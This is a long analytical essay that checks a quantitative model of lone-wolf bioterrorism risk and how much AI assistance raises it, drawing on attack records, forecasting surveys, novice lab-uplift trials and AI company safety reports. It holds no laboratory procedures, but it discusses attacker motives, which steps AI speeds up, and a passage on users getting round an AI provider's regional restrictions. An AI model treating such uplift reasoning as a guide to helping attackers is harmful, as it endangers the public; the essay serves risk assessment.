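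If only the third of graduates who keep going for three months gained the ten points, the average gain among graduates would be about three points instead of ten, and the scenario's result would fall from 1.1% to about 0.7%. That may be too low, because people who persist longer might gain more than ten points, and quick progress could persuade others not to give up. But a trial of this kind would not measure how many real attackers would last long enough to benefit.

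The trial would also be small. If half of the hundred participants used the current AI systems, ten percentage points would be five people. Righetti asks readers to assume that a separate team has replicated the finding. This removes some of the statistical doubt in the scenario, but a company with a single trial result would still face that doubt.

The planning trial does not visibly change the numbers, because operational success stays at 26% for graduates and others. Righetti assumes two effects cancel out: AI would help people with planning, but those who could make a virus only with its help would be less capable on average than those who could already do so alone. If the people who needed AI had the 20% success rate estimated for novices in general, the scenario's result would be about 0.9%. On these numbers, help with planning adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to the result.

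The uncertainty about the 26% also matters more here than in the baseline. Using the 50% from Righetti's text for graduates and others would bring the coaching scenario to almost 2%.

### Why risk rises less than capability

In Righetti's simulation, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The probability rises less because few of the newly capable people have PhDs. In the hand calculation, PhDs fall from 20% of capable people to about 3%, because their number only doubles while the number of capable graduates grows elevenfold and the number of capable others twentyfold.

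Graduates and others are much less likely to try, even after their rates double, so the average rate of trying among capable people falls from about 0.08 to 0.05 per million. The hand calculation gives nearly twelve times as many capable people. Their average rate is about 63% of the previous one, so the risk is a little over seven times as high. If the rates had not doubled, it would be only 4.4 times as high.

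In the coaching scenario, PhDs' share of the estimated risk falls from about 76% in the baseline to 21%, and graduates become the largest source, with 61%. A safeguard aimed at professional laboratories would therefore cover most of the estimated risk in the baseline but only a minority in the coaching scenario.

### When AI also helps to find a virus

Righetti's other scenario keeps all the changes from the coaching scenario and adds the discovery of a more dangerous virus. A team of experts working in a secure setting produces a design that most judges on a panel consider likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the deaths from an epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million.

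Righetti reports an annual probability of 1.3%, but multiplying the central values, a 5.64% chance of a release and 30%, gives 1.7%. The difference probably arises because 30% is not the middle of the simulated values. Righetti gives a range of 10% to 60% for this input, and the geometric mean of those endpoints is about 24%. Scaling the coaching scenario's 1.05% by 24/20 gives 1.3%.

Discovery therefore raises the annual probability by only about a quarter, from 1.05% to 1.3%. It mainly affects the number of deaths, which the annual probability of exceeding 10,000 deaths does not measure.

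| Scenario | Reported annual probability | Deaths per epidemic | Product | Reported deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | 2.5 million | 3,750 | 2,000 |
| Coaching | 1.05% | 2.5 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| Coaching and discovery | 1.3% | 10 million | 130,000 | 52,000 |

The reported deaths are about half of the product or less. They are medians of the simulated results, not means, although Righetti calls them expected deaths. Righetti uses lognormal distributions for many inputs, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and have a long tail of high values. A lognormal curve fitted to the baseline's 90% credible interval for yearly deaths has a mean of roughly 8,000, four times the reported 2,000.

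The same problem affects the annual probability. Someone unsure of the true rate should bet according to its mean, and a lognormal curve fitted to the baseline interval of 0.02% to 1.4% has a mean of roughly 0.35%. Someone who accepts all of Righetti's inputs should therefore put the probability of an epidemic next year closer to 0.35% than 0.15%.

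## How many people would try, and how often?

Nobody can directly count the people included in Righetti's rate of trying, which the GovAI report calls the "radicalization rate", and there is no recorded case of a terrorist starting an epidemic. An estimate has to start with what we can infer from zero cases, and then look at people who did something similar.

### What an empty record can establish

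With a constant annual probability p, n quiet years in a row have probability (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a long quiet spell very unlikely, so the usual upper limit is the value at which the spell would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives it the same way. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* gets the same number by assuming that every rate was equally plausible beforehand. Under that assumption, after a period with no events, there is a 95% chance that the expected number of events in that period was below three.

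The rule gives a limit, not a best guess. One common best guess is the Jeffreys estimate, which *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) applies to simulated rare events. It treats p as uncertain and begins with a U-shaped distribution, Beta(½, ½), that gives extra weight to values near zero and one. After S events in n years, Bayes' theorem turns this into Beta(S + ½, n − S + ½). The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the estimate is:

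(S + ½) / (n + 1)

With no events, this is the same as having seen half an event in n + 1 years.

Terrorists caused no epidemic in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/56, or 5.4% a year (5.2% without the approximation). The Jeffreys estimate, which starts from a U-shaped distribution, is 0.5/57, or 0.9%. Starting from a flat distribution gives 1/58, or 1.7%, nearly twice as much, because the data constrain the estimate so little.

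Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is well below all of these, but it is consistent with the record. The chance of 56 quiet years would be 92% at 0.15% a year and 43% at 1.5% a year. It would take 2,000 quiet years to bring the upper limit down to 0.15%.

Both formulas also count years like 1970, when nobody could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The lack of an engineered epidemic that year is weak evidence of what people would do with current tools. If only the last ten years resemble the present, the upper limit rises to 26% and the Jeffreys estimate to 4.5%. Better defences could lower the true rate. The formulas don't determine how many years to count.

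Even in a longer record, an absence of deliberate epidemics could mean either that nobody wanted to cause one or that those who did were unable to. These two explanations have very different implications if AI makes the work easier. Righetti therefore estimates willingness separately, using attempts and plots as well as successes.

### The record of attempts

Counts of biological attacks vary with what the compilers include. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or about 0.7 a year. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons by violent non-state groups and individuals lists 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, about four a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on other estimates to give a range of 0.35 to 3.5 a year, and notes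 that many of the incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in one study it uses, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone.

These totals are a poor guide to how often people try to start an epidemic, because they include cases such as someone sending a toxin to an enemy. Righetti asks whether each past attacker would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. This reduces a few dozen incidents to a handful, and including each one depends on a judgement about what the attacker would have done in different circumstances.

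### Three reference classes

Righetti measures the rate in attempts per million people per year. The first reference class is past biological plots. A database of attempts by violent groups and individuals contains 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents other than toxins. About half of the individuals whose education is known had a degree. A separate review by the researcher Rose Hadshar found about two cases in which people with science degrees might have switched to epidemic agents. Righetti settles on two cases in 30 years and a rate of about 0.01 per million.

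Righetti divides the two cases by 200 million person-years, but 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million, which would give 0.003 cases per million person-years. The report's appendix reaches 0.01 by counting half of the 13 cases, about six and a half, as would-be epidemic terrorists. The higher figure is therefore defensible only if one thinks that most people who pursued any living agent would have chosen a contagious one. Hadshar's cases also fit poorly in a model of lone wolves, because the one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and the six weaker ones were all groups.

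The second class is other violence. Righetti assumes that people try to cause epidemics about as often as Americans plot to assassinate their president, and puts this rate at 0.1 per million person-years, which the main text describes as 32 plots per 400 million. But the appendix gives 32 plots since the Second World War in an adult population averaging 175 million, or about 14 billion person-years. That is one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The main text seems to use the 400 million person-years per plot as if it were the total for all 32 plots, which would make its rate about forty times too high.

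A comparison with mass shootings also suggests that 0.1 is too high. Righetti counts 158 public mass shootings in the United States between 1976 and 2018, about 0.015 per million adults a year, and expects attempts at epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer. But the model uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, twice the rate of public mass shootings.

The third class starts from beliefs. Righetti considers apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist movements, and estimates their size from online communities and search traffic. The central estimate is that about 330,000 Americans hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, and about 27,000 of them accept violence. Figures for jihadist and far-right extremists suggest that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 acts on such beliefs in a year. A rate of one in 60,000 gives 0.45 violent acts a year. If about 22%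 of these were attempts at an epidemic, there would be 0.1 attempts a year among 210 million adults, or 0.0005 per million.

Each step is a guess, and the size of an online forum is especially weak evidence because many members are joking. Righetti treats the result as a lower bound because some attackers have no ideology, or adopt one only after deciding to kill.

| Evidence | Rate in Righetti's main text, per million people a year | Rate implied by the appendix |
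|---|---|---|
| Past biological plots | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| Presidential assassination plots | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Extreme beliefs and willingness to act | More than 0.00002 to 0.01 | 0.0005 (median) |
| Survey answers about biology PhDs | Less than 1 to 100 | About 10 |
| Survey answers about science graduates | Less than 0.01 to 100 | About 0.1 |

The appendix combines its evidence into a best guess of one person in a billion, or 0.001 per million, which is thirty times lower than the model's rate for graduates. The report doesn't explain the difference. The lower rate has little effect on the baseline, which comes mostly from PhDs. Using 0.001 per million for everyone without a PhD, and keeping Righetti's other values, lowers the hand-calculated baseline from 0.15% to 0.12%. But the same change lowers the estimate for the coaching scenario, in which AI makes many more graduates capable,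 from 1.1% to about 0.28%, even with the assumed doubling of attempts.

There are almost no attempts by PhDs to count. If none of the 150,000 has made a serious attempt in 30 years, that is zero attempts in 4.5 million person-years. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.67 per million person-years, and the Jeffreys estimate is 0.11. Righetti's 0.3 is between the two, so it is consistent with the evidence but only weakly supported by it. The reasons for giving PhDs a higher rate than other people are mostly qualitative. PhDs know that the option exists, and they have more reason to expect success.

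### Why Righetti discounts the survey

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what proportion of each group would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, with real intent to kill more than 10,000 people. Some answers reached 100 per million, and two respondents gave the equivalent of 1,000 per million. Righetti calls some of these unreasonably high, suspects that respondents misunderstood the question, and uses the survey only as an upper bound.

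The extreme answers have implausible consequences. At 100 per million, 2,000 of the world's 20 million science graduates would make a serious attempt every year. Some could hide their work, but it is hard to see how that many people could set up laboratories each year and leave so little trace.

The middle answers are harder to dismiss. For non-experts, the survey figure is about 0.1 per million, only about three times the rate the model uses for graduates. For people with expert training, it is about 10 per million, which would mean one or two attempts a year among biology PhDs. In Righetti's model, that would produce a release about every five years and an epidemic about every 25. The lack of known releases counts against the expert figure, though not decisively if few people had the necessary skills until recently. Respondents may also have trouble telling one in 100,000 from one in 10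 million, since neither corresponds to anything in ordinary experience.

Eleven people reviewed Righetti's estimate, and the median superforecaster among them gave a range of 0.01 to 1 per million for graduates, about three times higher than Righetti's. But the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and numbers, so they may have started from an estimate that was already too high.

### Is the wish to cause an epidemic vanishingly rare?

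Almost all the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that very few people want to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists seek attention for a cause, and bombs or assassinations achieve that with much less work. An epidemic would also kill the attacker's own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Terrorists are also often cautious about new methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft in the September 11, 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity.

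Some of these reasons are weaker for a person acting alone, who may have no supporters to protect. An epidemic would serve the motives of doomsday cults, people who think humanity should stop reproducing, and some radical environmentalists, and members of some online communities have openly discussed using disease. Someone who wants to shock the world might also be attracted by the novelty that deters cautious organisations. Several interviewees thought an attempt could happen about once in a generation, which is possible even if the motive is extremely rare. With 20 million science graduates in the world, even 0.0025 attempts per million graduates per year gives one attempt every 20 years.

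Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that such a motive can exist. Some members wanted the present world to end and expected to be the only survivors. The cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and kept trying after its attempts to spray a biological agent failed. The suspect in the 2001 letters, by contrast, was an anthrax researcher who may have wanted to win political support for a vaccine programme. That motive would give a skilled person a reason to frighten people, but not to kill as many as possible.

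In these two cases, the attackers with an apocalyptic motive lacked the skill, and the skilled suspect apparently had no such motive. Two cases can't show how often motive and skill occur together, but they are a reason to be careful about multiplying the number of skilled biologists by the rate of apocalyptic belief in the general population. Biologists might be more or less likely than other people to hold such beliefs.

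### Unreported plots, waves and imitation

Public databases miss some attempts. US state and local authorities do not have to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, and police may keep a foiled plot quiet. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists believed the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many.

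*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the problem. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare. If only 10% answer, the absence of reports is much weaker evidence. For terrorist plots, if the public learns of only a fraction d of attempts, the rule of three becomes 3/(d × n), so the upper limit would be thirty times higher if the record captured one attempt in thirty. Applied to Righetti's two biological plots, this correction would raise the rate from 0.003 to 0.1 per million. Underreporting could therefore offset the arithmetic errors, but only if plots to cause epidemics are as well hidden as specialists think toxin plots are. Toxins are much easier to obtain, so there may be far more abandoned toxin plots missing from the record.

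This correction applies to attempts, not to epidemics. An outbreak that killed more than 10,000 people would be noticed, although investigators might mistake a deliberate one for a natural one.

A forecast based on the long-run average can also be badly wrong for a particular year. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* identified 353 incidents, an average of about seven a year. The number reached 32 in 2016, then fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021.

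Imitation is one possible cause of such waves. Some studies have found that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them, and people with no connection to a group carried out about half of the jihadist attacks in the West during the 2010s wave. A widely reported biological plot could also inspire imitators, even if it failed. But COVID-19 showed the whole world what an epidemic can do, and it does not seem to have increased al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons. Righetti cautions that lone wolves may respond differently.

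### Would easier means bring more attempts?

Righetti compares someone who expects a year of work to give a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months to give a 20% chance. The second person's chance per month of work is 80 times as high. The doubling of attempts in the coaching scenario looks modest by comparison.

Even a large improvement in the odds of success would influence only people who want to cause an epidemic but consider it too difficult. Specialists told Righetti that Aum Shinrikyo and the American mail bomber Ted Kaczynski might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them, which suggests that some such people exist, but nobody has measured how many. Some people might also switch to biology from another form of violence, which would raise the rate of epidemic attempts without changing the total number of violent people.

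People respond to how easy they think an attack would be, and they may be wrong. A chatbot that sounds confident could lead people it can't help to attempt an attack, which would raise the number of attempts but lower their average chance of success. An estimate that included the extra attempts but treated the new attackers as equally capable would then overstate the risk. An estimate could also understate the risk if AI helps more than people realise and attempts increase only after a publicised success.

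### What misuse reports add

AI companies can now see some of what people ask their models for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. The researchers got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some obscured the purpose of their work. Three cases involved research on viruses, and two mainly concerned toxins or venoms. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm.

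Anthropic's disclosure that it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons is weak evidence about terrorism, although Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, writes that it "added fuel" to the debate over whether to slow AI progress. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not tell whether the research had a legitimate purpose, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody openly announces a plan to kill everyone. The secrecy could also be innocent, because scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve must hide their location to use Claude for any purpose.

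The cases also fit Righetti's model poorly, because it covers only lone wolves and several of the people involved had links to state institutions or national research programmes. They are more relevant to estimates that include government weapons programmes, but even there a person's intentions may not determine whether they contribute to a weapon. Anthropic points out that most of the scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

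No one can calculate a rate from the five cases either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and does not say how many users it examined to find them or what share of such activity it would detect. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search gives a period and a total, but the number of people who meant harm could still be zero or several.

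The disclosure does show that skilled people want AI help with sensitive biology enough to work around restrictions, and that some are hard to keep out. After one ban, the operator of a service used by virologists was back within days. This evidence helps in estimating how likely any attackers would be to use AI, but not how many attackers there are.

Company data could in principle do better. Suppose a company reviewed a year of conversations from 100 million adults, could recognise every serious attempt to cause an epidemic, and found none. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03 per million, the same rate Righetti uses for graduates. If the company could recognise only one attempt in ten, the limit would be 0.3 per million, too high to test that estimate. Either limit would also apply only to people willing to use a monitored service, and a careful attacker could use an open-weight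 model, which anyone can download and run privately.

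## How much does AI raise the chance that an attempt succeeds in the laboratory?

Most attempts in Righetti's model fail in the laboratory, where the baseline success rates are 20% for biology PhDs, 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for other people. AI companies' biology tests should help update these numbers, although they don't directly measure how often attempts succeed.

### From a test result to a model input

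A written test measures how often an AI system's answers are right. To produce a virus using those answers, a person also has to ask the right questions, notice bad advice, carry out good advice by hand, and keep going after failures. A supervised trial includes these difficulties, but its organisers provide the laboratory and equipment and pay participants to attend, which is support that someone working alone and in secret doesn't have.

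Righetti's separate number for operational success covers these extra obstacles, so a modeller can use a trial result for laboratory success without counting the obstacles twice. But if the trial tested each laboratory task separately, the estimate can still miss the difficulty of combining the tasks into one project.

The modeller must also decide whether to carry over the trial's result as a ratio or as a percentage-point gain. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 15%, which is a 1.5-fold improvement and a gain of five percentage points. Graduates in Righetti's model start at 1%, so applying the ratio gives 1.5% and adding the percentage points gives 6%. With the model's other baseline values unchanged, the annual probability of an epidemic would be 0.17% using the ratio and 0.31% using the percentage-point gain. The ratio makes more sense if AI helps with one step out of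 several, because most people would still fail at the others. The percentage-point gain makes more sense if a fixed share of the people who would otherwise fail succeed with AI's help. Righetti's coaching scenario uses percentage points.

### Persistence and skill

The 1% figure for graduates combines how long people keep trying with how likely they are to succeed in that time. Righetti assumes that the number still trying halves with every doubling of the time spent, so of those who put in one month, a share of about 1/t would last t months. About 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for twelve and 4% for two years. One passage in the report starts the count at six weeks, but the percentages only fit a start at one month.

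These numbers come from past bomb and biological plots, a survey of experts and superforecasters, and studies of how terrorists prepare. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The estimate for twelve months has a 90% credible interval of 2% to 30%.

For skill, the median survey respondent gave graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. The table combines the two, assuming that nobody succeeds in less than three months.

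| How long graduates keep trying | Share of graduates | Chance of success | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |

The total is 0.97%, close to Righetti's 1%. Righetti calculates that 63% of graduates' successes come from people who work for at least a year and 85% from people who work for at least six months. The 63% share falls to around 40% with the persistence figures from survey respondents, who thought that only about 5% would last a year.

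Righetti concludes that AI would have to help people within three to six months to make a large difference. The table shows that even if AI guaranteed success to every graduate who worked for a year, the average would rise only to about 8.4%, short of the 11% in the coaching scenario, because most people would have given up too early to benefit.

Faster work would help those people too. Because the share still trying after time t is about 1/t, an AI system that halved the time needed for every stage would double the number of people who reach each one. The average would then rise from 1% to about 2%, or to about 4% with a fourfold speed-up. To raise it to 11%, AI would probably have to improve people's odds as well as their speed.

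The baseline for graduates varies from about 0.4% to 2.6% across Righetti's ranges for persistence alone. Skill is even more uncertain. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. A panel of twelve experts had earlier estimated 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. The survey implied about 11% for PhDs, and a rough calculation from error rates in other technical work gave 13% for PhDs and 0.02% for graduates. Righetti's estimates of 20% for PhDs and 1% for graduates are compromises, with intervals of 5% to 50% and 0.1% to 4%.

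### Written tests

The best-known written test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forecasting Research Institute used to define the AI capability behind its 1.5% estimate. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and often include an image. Each lists several statements, and a correct answer must pick out all the true ones. With four statements, a random guess is right one time in sixteen.

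Expert virologists average 22.1% on this test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on safety tests published with the model in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. These scores are so close that the test is no longer much use for telling new models apart. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 already outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialties.

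However, experts wrote the questions, so each one already contains the right details in the right vocabulary. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to include.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult written and computer-based tasks from eight test sets, some with AI and some with only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison probably favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

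The sample was small, and much of the written work came from ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it. Participants also knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The most useful finding may be that AI systems working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices didn't get all the help the AI could give, even when they only had to write down an answer, though more practised users might get more of it.

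### The eight-week trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and graders did not know who had used AI. Righetti was a senior author, so the trial and the lone-wolf model are not entirely independent.

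Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI of about −10 to +7 percentage points. The ten-point gain that defines Righetti's coaching scenario is above this range.

That is evidence against Righetti's scenario for the models of mid-2025, but the trial did not reproduce the conditions of that scenario. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, about one month of full-time work instead of three. They did the tasks separately, and some of the tasks were simpler than real laboratory work. These differences in the tasks may also explain why 6.6% finished without AI, when the survey behind Righetti's model gave graduates only a 0.8% chance after three months, or the survey respondents may have underestimated novices. The trial is therefore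 better evidence about how much AI changes the success rate than about how many people would succeed at the whole process.

The trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but fewer did. With so few finishers, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time and would miss even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

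Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would reduce success by about a quarter, perhaps because bad advice wastes people's time. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

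The interval is therefore consistent with no effect or a substantial one, but not with an elevenfold increase like the one in the coaching scenario. It ends just below the interval for written tasks, which starts at 2.63. The two studies used many of the same models, so better AI can't explain why the measured benefit was so much larger on written tasks.

The factor of 1.42 applies to a single task, but a real attempt requires many tasks in a row. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five tasks by that factor, the chance of completing all five would rise almost sixfold. The trial showed no sign of this compounding. Its estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But that result covers only three simplified tasks, fewer than a real attempt would require.

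The trial showed clearer signs that AI helped with partial progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Partial progress matters because so many people in Righetti's model give up early. If AI mainly gets people further in the same time, an eight-week trial could show almost no difference in completions while a longer one showed a considerable difference.

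### What the results would do to the annual probability

The next table applies each result to graduates only and keeps Righetti's other baseline values. Every row except the last treats the result as a ratio.

| Evidence | Effect of AI | Graduates' laboratory success | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | None | 1% | 0.15% |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | 1.42-fold (0.74 to 2.62) | 1.4% | 0.17% (0.145% to 0.20%) |
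| Zhang and colleagues, written tasks | 4.16-fold (2.63 to 6.87) | 4.2% | 0.25% (0.20% to 0.34%) |
| Righetti's imagined trial | Ten percentage points | 11% | 0.47% |

The second row best represents the mid-2025 models, and it adds very little to the baseline. The third row shows the result of treating written accuracy as laboratory skill, which the trial suggests is a mistake.

Neither study measured AI's effect on biology PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. If AI doubled their chance of success in the laboratory and helped nobody else, the annual probability would be 0.27%, higher than the top of the range for graduates in the laboratory trial. Trials with novices are useful because there are so many novices, but even a very large one would not measure how much AI helps PhDs.

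### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the trial's result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques rather than read about them. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better chatbots won't help much.

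In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND, they reviewed participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with a planning step that needed no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials chose correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work seemed to account for nearly all the failures.

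The notebooks showed that many people requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had a faulty plan. The models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

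If all 60 people had followed a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is an upper limit, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more careful in the laboratory too. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they don't measure how often people without AI made the same errors. Still, the reanalysis casts doubt on the trial as proof that poor manual skill is the obstacle for novices.

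*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. It comes from the same organisation as the reanalysis and draws mainly on the writers' own years in laboratories. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which many people expected novices to need a mentor for. But 93% of that group did not complete the core tasks, so inexperience was not a trivial barrier, at least over eight weeks.

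### What newer models can do

The models tested in the trial are now more than a year old, and the main evidence on newer models comes from the companies' own tests. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known biological or chemical weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones.

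Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, puts that model in the same category and reports only modest differences between the two.

CB-1 resembles the coaching scenario in that both concern people with science degrees, but Anthropic applies the label as a precaution and acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached the threshold. The definition also doesn't quantify "significantly help". A model that made graduates 1.4 times as likely to succeed and one that made them eleven times as likely might both qualify, though they imply very different risks in Righetti's model.

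The evidence behind the classification comes mostly from written plans and expert opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median biology rating was 2, for help that "saves expert meaningful time". Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, much as novices in the laboratory trial often acted on bad advice. This suggests that AI may help PhDs more reliably than graduates.

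Small exercises with teams have given mixed results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that non-expert teams found Mythos 5 helpful in planning an attack, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outscored all three teams with relevant specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher. With so few teams, neither ranking is reliable, but both results suggest that AI narrows the gap between general biologists and specialists on paper.

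Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called that decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It reached the same decision for Claude Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

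Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it, and doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden jump in advance. He had earlier objected, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that Anthropic made CB-2 harder to reach by changing its definition from significant help to replacing world-leading specialists. This matters to anyone who uses the thresholds as model inputs, because a classification can stay the same when the capability, the definition or both have changed.

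OpenAI also uses two levels of biological capability, "High" and "Critical", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for each. SecureBio's outside assessment, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found the company's latest flagship model highly capable, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biology.

Some newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records up to a point where scientists had to choose the next experiment. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They often had the necessary knowledge, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out, but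 a novice could not supply that hint. The 41% figure could understate the agents' judgement, because some good choices may have differed from the laboratory's.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. High scores on the older tests may therefore overstate how much AI would help a struggling novice.

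*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another of the new tests, a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself. If an AI system could direct automated equipment to do the physical work, people's manual skill would matter less, and trials of novices working by hand would measure the wrong thing. However, a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real laboratory, and an attacker would still need access to the equipment.

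The newer evidence suggests that the 1.42-fold estimate is probably too low for the models of late 2026, because their advice is better and bad advice caused many of the failures, but it doesn't show by how much. Repeating the eight-week trial with current models, and preferably with more time, would measure graduates' laboratory success better than another written test.
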